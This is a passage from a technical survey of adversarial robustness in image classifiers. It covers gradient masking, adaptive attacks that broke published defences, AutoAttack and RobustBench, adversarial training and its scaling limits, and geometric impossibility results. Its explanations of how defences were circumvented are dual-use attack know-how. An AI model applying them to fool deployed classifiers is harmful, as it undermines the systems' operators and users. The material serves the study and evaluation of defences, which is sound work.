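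**Very deep computation.** Some defences run a network over and over, feeding each output into the next run. PixelDefend, for instance, used an image-generating model to replace each picture with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. The gradient through such a loop is a product of many factors and can vanish or explode. A factor of 0.9 at each of 200 steps leaves less than a billionth of the original. An evaluator can skip the loop when computing the gradient, as with a non-differentiable step, or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. The first method reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46 to 9 per cent. The attack on Defense-GAN, a similar defence for MNIST digits, was only partly successful, working 45 per cent of the time.

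Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger perturbation budget does not make the attack more successful.

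If an attacker does worse with more power, the attack is probably not working properly. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for marks on ballot papers, reports a clear case. One classifier was still right 16 per cent of the time under a multi-step attack with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture.

A defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports severe masking even in a model that was differentiable from end to end.

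### Thirteen defences with better tests

An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence being tested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether this meant the new defences were sound, they attacked thirteen from three leading conferences, chosen for a variety of ideas, and weakened every one. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams agreed that the attack worked, and the other did not reply. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

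| Defence | Measure | Original attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Share of attacks detected | 71.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Robust accuracy | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, first version | Robust accuracy | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, second version | Robust accuracy | 55% | 37% |

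k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero. Its designers intended this to destroy the gradient, since a tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive. They tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with examples transferred from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, which smoothed out the jumps.

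The last defence in the table has a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class. It was harder to fault than the others, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. But the loss that its developers had used for their own adaptive attack was flawed. For the second version, that loss rose with the score of the most confident wrong detector, so an attack could increase it by raising all the scores equally, without changing the answer. The new attack targeted one wrong class at a time and pushed that class's score above the others.

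Other faults were more basic. Several teams reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence. One team's version of PGD left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient, so it hardly changed the image when the classifier was confident. Another defence was so random that it misclassified 5 to 10 per cent of unaltered test images on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified. In several cases, adding a new defence to adversarial training left the classifier less robust than adversarial training alone did, because the attack used during training was too weak.

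Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with existing techniques, and they call the problem methodological rather than technical. But no single attack would have defeated all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### What a fixed test can do

A public ranking nevertheless needs to test every classifier the same way, and AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, provides that test. Three of its four attacks use gradients. The fourth uses only the classifier's scores, so it can still work when gradients are useless. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry with the same images, norm and budget, so a team can no longer raise its reported accuracy by choosing a weak attack or too few steps. It accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, give the same answer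 each time and contain no optimisation loop, which excludes the usual causes of gradient masking. If someone finds a stronger attack on an entry, RobustBench can list the lower accuracy.

A fixed test can still use an attack with the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add "dummy" classes to a classifier so that attacked images can be assigned to them harmlessly. AutoAttack searches for any label other than the correct one, and a dummy class is the easiest to reach. The attack stops there and records a success, although the result does not harm the defender. The reported robustness of such defences is therefore too high, and running the same attack for longer would not correct it.

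### Purification by diffusion models

Later defences applied PixelDefend's idea with better image generators called diffusion models. A diffusion model creates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To purify an image, the defender adds enough noise to hide an attacker's changes, uses the model to remove the noise, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) is the best-known version.

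Diffusion purification is random and applies a large network many times, so it combines two of the usual causes of gradient masking. Exact gradients also take a lot of time and memory to compute. In 2023 Lee and Kim found that earlier tests had overestimated the method's robustness, and stronger attacks reduced DiffPure's robustness well below the published figures. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one, so the extra computation would not count as protection on their view.

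### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that seemed to avoid the mistakes of earlier ones. It gives a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and takes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by adjusting the scores so that no very confident layer or class can dominate, then taking each class's third-highest score across the layers. They reported high robust accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training. They also reported a less usual result, that features of a cat appeared when they altered a blank picture to raise the network's score for "cat". This is typical of robust classifiers and suggests that the gradients are meaningful.

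In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first tested the original attack by altering the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example within the budget. The attack found one for only 60 per cent of the images. They then built a stronger attack in stages, each including the ones before. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

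| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further adjustments, including a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax while searching for the adversarial change to the image caused the largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. The classifier did produce cat-like pictures, but ME-Net had already shown that a classifier can do this without being robust.

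Fort found that an earlier version of the re-evaluation also had an error. It applied its attack in several stages and measured the budget afresh at each one, which allowed changes up to ten times too large. The corrected attack stays within the budget, and Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

### From 2025: automated attacks and new defences

Rebuilding an attack for every defence takes expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this work. A model has to write an attack on a published image defence, and its score depends on how far the attack lowers the defence's accuracy. *AutoAdvExBench* gives two reasons for choosing this task: such defences are much easier to break than traditional security systems, and a model that succeeded would be producing research-quality results. The benchmark also directly tests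 Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

The cycle continued in 2026 with defences against black-box attackers, who see the classifier's scores and estimate a gradient from how they change. These defences adjust the scores to mislead the search. In February, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reported that the leading method of this kind was vulnerable to adaptive attack, and proposed a replacement. In October, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposed another, which shifts the scores in a consistently misleading direction. Attackers can remove random noise by averaging over many queries, but this should not work against a constant bias. Both defences passed adaptive tests run by their own developers, as had most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

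### Weak tests or a losing position

One explanation for this record is that researchers test their own defences badly. The people who broke the defences in 2020 and 2024 used known techniques, and many of the original tests had faults that their authors could have caught. The designers of one randomised defence at ICLR 2018, for example, had tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step. Where authors did use a strong attack, their claims held. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claim made for another ICLR 2018 defence, though it was a robust accuracy of just 16 per cent at about half the usual perturbation budget.

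The other explanation is that the defender has the harder task. An attacker can study the finished defence and needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that no method can work, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Even careful authors would therefore tend to overestimate their defences. The 2020 results support this explanation, since adaptive testing had become normal by then and all thirteen defences still fell short of their claims. The difficulties specialists had with evaluation also support it. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector failed, and Zhang and colleagues' first evaluation contained a serious bug.

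Attackers have the same advantage against every defence, which makes overestimates of robustness likely, but adversarial training with multi-step attacks has largely withstood them. It was among the nine defences from ICLR 2018 that Athalye and colleagues tested, and they could not push it below its claimed accuracy. They measured 47 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Better testing would have corrected the published figures but not made the classifiers any safer, since Tramèr and colleagues brought most of the thirteen defences they tested down to the accuracy of an undefended baseline. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still counted adversarial training among the few defences that survive adaptive attack, though it still reduces accuracy on clean images.

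## 2017 to 2026: adversarial training and where it stalls

One-step adversarial training had left networks open to attacks with more steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against a multi-step attack, and their method underlies the leading classifiers on RobustBench today. On CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the best robust accuracy (the share of pictures classified correctly under attack) has risen from about 46 per cent in 2017 to about 74 per cent.

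### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that keep the average loss small after an attacker has made each image as harmful as the budget allows. With θ for the weights, the objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where f is the network with weights θ, the average runs over images x with correct labels y, and δ runs over every change within the budget. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no image would have a harmful change within the budget, so the network would also withstand attacks that nobody had invented yet.

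The defender approximates the inner maximum with PGD. The attack starts from a random change within the budget and repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g)),

where g is the input gradient at the current altered image and α is the step size. The clip operation is the projection: it moves any entry of δ that has passed +ε or −ε back to that limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Suppose the random start puts one pixel value 3/255 above its original, and its gradient entry stays positive. The value moves to 5/255, 7/255 and then 9/255 above the original, and the projection returns it to 8/255. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, a pixel value can also turn back.

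The training loop repeats four operations:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Give each image a random starting change within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

The defender has to run the attack again for every batch because the weights have changed since the last one.

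The fourth operation may not reduce the worst-case loss, because adjusting the weights also changes which δ is the most harmful. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst δ is enough to reduce this loss despite that change. But networks with rectified linear units are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds the worst δ only approximately. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

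They also checked whether PGD tends to get stuck at weak attacks. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients. The experiment cannot rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to. Even among gradient attacks, more searching lowered accuracy further. Their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 87.3 per cent on clean images, 56.1 per cent under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8 per cent under twenty.

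The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues explain that a robust boundary must go around a whole box of permitted variants for each image, so it needs a more complicated shape than a boundary that only separates the images. For CIFAR-10, they made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

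### What ten attack steps cost

Later work usually attacks each training image with ten PGD steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, expressed the computation this requires in units of one forward pass, in which the network computes its scores for a batch of images. An ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that computes the gradients.

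A PGD step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which takes less compute than usual because it finds the gradient for the pixels but not the weights. Each step takes two units, so ten steps take 20. The version of adversarial training that Bartoldson and colleagues used also takes one unit to compute the network's scores on the clean images, and six for the final loss and weight update, which involve both clean and attacked images. The total is 27 units, nine times the compute of ordinary training. The PGD steps for an image must also run one after another, because each starts where the previous one ended.

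### TRADES

Mądry's objective contains only attacked images, so the defender has no direct control over accuracy on ordinary ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, provided that control with a method called TRADES. They divided a classifier's robust error into two parts. One is the share of unaltered images that it gets wrong. The other is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change can push them across. TRADES has a term for each part:

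L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the network when its prediction for the attacked image differs from its prediction for the unaltered one, whatever the correct label is. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives D as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At the unaltered image the two predictions are identical, so D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The attack therefore has to start by adding a little random noise to the image.

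The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the defender gives up. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked each version with PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy gets steadily worse as β increases. Going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.0 point.

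An invented example from Zhang and colleagues shows how extreme the conflict between accuracy and robustness can be. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Theorists have since studied whether classifiers of real images face a similar trade-off.

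With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6 per cent robust accuracy and 84.9 per cent clean accuracy. Mądry's network reached 47.0 per cent robust accuracy in the same test. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, and researchers believed its method was a large improvement.

### Robust overfitting

Much of that improvement depended on when training stopped. An ordinary network usually keeps getting better on test images even after it has memorised its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks do not. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. It reached 56.8 per cent shortly after the first planned reduction in the size of the weight updates, then fell to 48.6 per cent by the end, even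 though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting.

Stopping training when robust accuracy peaked brought Mądry's method level with TRADES, whose published figure also came from a network saved early. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9 to 49.4 per cent. Both peaks are slightly too high because the test images were used to choose which version of the network to keep, but the comparison between them is fair. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3 per cent to 14.5 per cent.

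Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and training on cropped or blended pictures. Changing the size of the network did not remove the overfitting either. Only adding unlabelled images worked better than early stopping. This suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures are too few for the task, and most of the later gains on CIFAR-10 came with more pictures.

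### How the CIFAR-10 record rose

The second term of TRADES does not use the correct label, so a defender can apply it to unlabelled photographs. In 2019 a classifier trained with such photographs reached 59.53 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, according to an older copy of the RobustBench table on Carlini's website. *Auto-ART* (2026), which uses the leaderboard to test an automated evaluation tool, lists 65.87 per cent for a 2020 classifier with a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16.

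Researchers then turned to synthetic images, which image generators can produce in any quantity. In 2021, a network of the same design trained with generated images reached 66.10 per cent. In 2023, a better generator and 50 million synthetic images raised the record to 70.69 per cent, and another team added 0.4 points by changing the network's design. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71 per cent in 2024 with 300 million distinct synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of real training images in CIFAR-10.

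| Year | What was new | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against multi-step PGD | 45.8% | PGD, 20 steps |
| 2019 | TRADES, with early stopping | 56.6% | PGD, 20 steps |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.5% | AutoAttack |
| 2020 | A much larger network | 65.9% | AutoAttack |
| 2021 | Synthetic images | 66.1% | AutoAttack |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | 70.7% | AutoAttack |
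| 2023 | A modified network design | 71.1% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a longer training run | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| 2024 | An extra operation added after training | 75.3% | AutoAttack |

The first two figures come from a weaker attack and would be lower under AutoAttack. Entries often differ in several ways at once, so the table does not isolate the effect of each change. But the training objective hardly changed after 2019. Bartoldson and colleagues still used TRADES, with β = 5 and ten PGD steps.

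The highest figure is also the least certain. *MeanSparse* (2024) inserts an operation before each activation function in a network that has already had adversarial training. The operation replaces each internal value with its average over the training set when the two are close. Added to the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, it gave 75.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6 per cent on clean images. But the operation has no gradient where its output is constant, and this is a well-known cause of gradient masking.

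On CIFAR-100, the masking inflated MeanSparse's measured accuracy. According to RobustBench, MeanSparse raised a network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67 to 44.78 per cent. A later attack, which computed gradients through a smooth substitute for MeanSparse's operation, lowered it to 42.25 per cent, below the plain network's accuracy. RobustBench lists the plain network first and the MeanSparse version second, so it evidently ranks entries by the lowest accuracy demonstrated. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the network from Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. That order would make sense if a similar attack had pushed MeanSparse below that network's 73.71 per cent, so 73.71 per cent is the safer figure for the record.

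Either way, the record dates from 2024, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still found no newer model on the leaderboard in July 2026. For ImageNet at 4/255, the best entry it lists has 62.12 per cent robust accuracy and 78.80 per cent clean accuracy, and all 30 entries average 46.69 per cent robust accuracy. The best ImageNet entry is a large transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, whereas wide convolutional networks lead on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse, so the same doubt applies to it.

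### A scaling law with a ceiling

If more data and larger networks produced most of the gains, a defender might hope to finish the job by continuing in the same direction. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this would go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the results to a formula that researchers had already used for language models:

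loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Poorer images make extra data less useful and raise E.

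The formula showed that the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, scored about one point higher, at 71.59 per cent. The run that set the 73.71 per cent record was also planned using the formula's predictions. The formula predicted the loss for two sets of synthetic images not used to fit it, so it is reliable at least near the range of the experiments.

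Even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality, predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, which is also the study's estimate of human performance. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The study's record run used a little over 10²¹ FLOPs, so this estimate extrapolates to almost a billion times as much computation.

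No experiment can observe E directly. The fit infers it from how quickly the curve flattens, and a small error in that rate can change the estimate a lot when the curve is extrapolated this far. A second formula, which treated image quality differently, put E at 0.52 instead of 0.48, and converting losses into accuracies required another fitted curve. All the runs used one family of networks, one dataset and one training method. They are good evidence that scaling up this method takes a great deal of compute to gain a few more points. They are much weaker evidence for a ceiling at exactly 90 per cent, and little can be inferred from them about training methods that nobody has tried.

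### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

The ceiling might be below 100 per cent for a simpler reason. The usual test assumes that no change within 8/255 alters what a picture shows. If some changes do, a classifier that correctly labels the altered picture will be marked wrong.

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and then the originals. On average, they did 25 per cent worse on the altered images. Assuming they would have correctly labelled the other 7,371 attacked images, which the network classified correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46 per cent, almost the same as the predicted plateau.

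This is the source of the claim that about 10 per cent of attacked images no longer fit their labels. That figure is the average human error, which includes mistakes on clear pictures. The team also counted invalid pictures directly. They called an altered picture valid if two of its four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. This gave a lower figure of 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3 per cent of the test set. In 39 per cent of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the picture into a different animal or vehicle. The rest showed nothing clear. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate rises to 96.46 per cent.

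The panel consisted of three colleagues who knew what the study was about, and the exact percentages could easily change with a larger one. The colleagues also saw every altered picture before its original, which may have helped them with the originals. The evidence that some pictures are invalid is stronger, because anyone can look at an altered frog that now resembles a bird, and the team published some of the images as a quiz. The count also doesn't cover every harmful change. AutoAttack altered each picture to fool one network, so a picture that survived the attack may still have a permitted variant that would mislead people.

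The close match between the human estimate and the scaling law is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain enough that it could be partly luck. Bad test images explain only part of the gap between networks and people, because the best network still trails people by 17 points on the corrected test.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with an undefended classifier's. Bunzel used published accuracies to compare 186 RobustBench models with the best undefended model for the same dataset, and with an undefended version of the same network, or of a similar network if no figure existed. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the defended models lose on average.

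| Dataset and budget | Models | Loss against the same or a similar network | Exact matches only | Loss against the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The comparison between matched networks comes closest to isolating the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. The gap to the best model also reflects newer designs and larger training sets, so not all of it is due to the defence. It is still the relevant figure for a company choosing between the most accurate classifier available and a robust one.

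Just over half of the 184 matched models were compared with a similar network rather than an identical one, so the exact matches have their own column. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR-10 models were also trained on extra data. If their undefended counterparts were not, the matched gap understates the loss caused by the defense.

The averages include many old models, and newer ones do better. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.9 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best undefended model, which is right 99.5 per cent of the time. The most robust model on Bunzel's list is right 93.6 per cent of the time, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes as the undefended one. One entry combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and loses only 4.3 points.

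### Robust to one kind of change

All of these gains apply to the set of changes that the defender chose for training. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with other budgets and found that they did at least as well against smaller changes as against those used in training. But their MNIST network, trained with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, lost accuracy sharply when ε rose just above 0.3. Accuracy has to fall by 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, but this network's accuracy fell before that point.

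An attacker who switches to a different norm can use pictures that training never produced. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, for example, lets a single pixel value change by far more than the eight steps allowed in ℓ∞ training at 8/255. Some protection carries over. The MNIST network kept good accuracy under ℓ2 changes large enough to confuse a person, although this was measured only with PGD and a better attack might lower it. For ten CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ changes, *Auto-ART* reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points, apparently the accuracy lost when the attacker can choose among several norms. RobustBench keeps a separate table for each norm, and the leading CIFAR-10 entries for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 are different networks.

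Rotations lie much further outside the budget. Turning a 32 × 32 picture by five degrees moves its corners by about two pixels. Where a dark outline with a value of 40 meets a bright sky with a value of 200, a shift of even one pixel can change a value by 160, twenty times what the ℓ∞ budget allows. A 5 × 5 pixel patch covers only 2.4 per cent of the picture, but the attacker can set each of its values to anything from 0 to 255. The min-max objective at 8/255 includes neither kind of change, so a low loss on it is no evidence of resistance to them.

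The defender can include other kinds of change in the inner maximum. Rice and colleagues list work that does this for image transformations, other distance measures and several kinds of change at once. The defender then has to name each kind in advance and find an attack of that kind strong enough to train against.

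## From 2018: does high-dimensional geometry make errors unavoidable?

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but left it far below clean accuracy. In 2018 several groups asked whether any method could close the gap, and looked for limits that hold for every possible classifier. Their proofs all use isoperimetry but make different assumptions about images, and how much they imply about real images depends on those assumptions.

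### Isoperimetry and the Gaussian case

The classical isoperimetric inequality states that, of all closed surfaces around a given volume, the sphere has the smallest area. The theorems about classifiers use a related fact about how much a set grows when every point within a distance r of it is added. The set could be all the inputs a classifier gets wrong. If it holds a fixed share of the data, isoperimetry gives a minimum for its growth, whatever its shape. In high dimensions, even the slowest-growing set can include almost all the data at a small r.

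The simplest example is a standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate of a point is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here the slowest-growing shape is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a classifier errs on a share α of the points, the share within r of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + r),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. At r = 2.33 the expression becomes Φ(0), so at least half of all points lie within 2.33 of an error. At r = 4.65 the share is 99 per cent.

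The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, because only the direction at right angles to the boundary matters, and the spread in any one direction is 1. But the length of a typical point grows with the square root of the dimension. For the 150,528 values of a picture 224 pixels square, it is about 388, so 2.33 is a very small step. Lowering the error rate helps surprisingly little:

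| Error rate | Half of all points lie within | Share of a typical point's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.8% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 1.5% |

Suppose pictures followed such a distribution, with each pixel value varying independently with a standard deviation of a quarter of the range. If a classifier got 1 per cent of these pictures wrong, half of them would lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.58 of an error. That is not much more than the limit of 0.5 that RobustBench sets for far smaller pictures. But the calculation describes coloured noise rather than photographs, whose pixel values do not vary independently.

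### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task for which they could prove a similar bound. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 or 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. They then ran PGD, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its correct label could not change. The attack still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

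The theorem covers any classifier for this task. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p and there are n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. For an error rate of one in ten million, this gives 0.23, so the network's errors were only a little closer than they had to be. Networks with quite different designs, including one with eight layers and 29 million weights, also came close to the limit. On this task, the only way to push errors much further away is to make far fewer of them. Detecting altered inputs cannot work either, because almost every error lies close to some correctly classified point, so nothing distinguishes it.

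The theorem does not limit the robustness of a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, most of the 500 coefficients that shape the ellipsoid were wrong and the adversarial examples remained, although the estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a robust classifier for the spheres. High dimension therefore does not rule out robustness on this task, but it makes a classifier with a tiny error rate almost as vulnerable to attack as one with a moderate error rate.

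### Pictures from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption closer to real images. Suppose a generator turns a list of d independent Gaussian numbers into a picture, as many image-generating networks do. Suppose also that the generator is smooth, so that moving the list by a distance t changes the picture by at most L·t. Any classifier of the pictures also divides the lists into classes. The Gaussian inequality shows that most lists lie near a boundary between classes, and smoothness means that the matching pictures do too. If no class holds more than half of the pictures, the share whose label changes within a distance η is at least

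1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2L²).

At η = 2L this is 83 per cent. If pictures are scaled to a typical length of about √d, a change of 2L is small whenever L is much smaller than √d.

This theorem counts every change of label, including one where the altered picture really does belong to the new class, so it holds even for a perfect classifier or a person. Fawzi and colleagues point out that, by the same theorem, if people do withstand small changes, then natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

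They also calculated the limit for a generator with d = 100, trained on CIFAR-10. For any classifier, a change of at most 10 per cent of the picture's length must be enough to alter the label of a quarter of the generator's pictures. An ordinary network needed changes of only 0.02 per cent for a quarter of the pictures, and an adversarially trained one needed 0.2 per cent. Even the adversarially trained network was 50 times more fragile than the theorem requires, so the theorem explains little of its weakness.

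### Classes that are spread out

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, dropped the generator and assumed only that the pictures of a class are not too tightly packed. Pictures with n values between 0 and 1 fill a cube in n dimensions. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 is the density of an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube, then a random picture of the class is either misclassified already or can be pushed to another label by an ℓ2 change of at most ε, with a probability of at least

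1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.97 per cent. But U can be enormous. If the pictures in a CIFAR-10 class were spread evenly over the darker half of the range for each of the 3,072 values, the class's density would be 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18.4, 37 times the RobustBench limit. Real classes are probably packed much more tightly, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values.

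The theorem is weakest for the ℓ∞ norm, which most robustness research uses. The formula is the same, but ε can never usefully exceed 1. At the usual budget of 8/255, even with U = 1, the lower bound on the probability is about −4, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that a better proof would not help much, because some sets in the cube do grow about as slowly under ℓ∞ changes as the bound allows. A tighter version of the bound does give some guarantee for classes that fill a very small part of the cube.

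They also tested whether higher dimension alone makes classifiers easier to fool, by replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 change needed to fool every classifier. The image's own ℓ2 norm doubles too, so the task gets no harder to defend, as Tanay and Griffin had found for a linear classifier. Ordinary networks did become more fragile on the larger digits, but adversarially trained ones matched the theorem, which suggests that the added fragility came from ordinary training rather than from the geometry.

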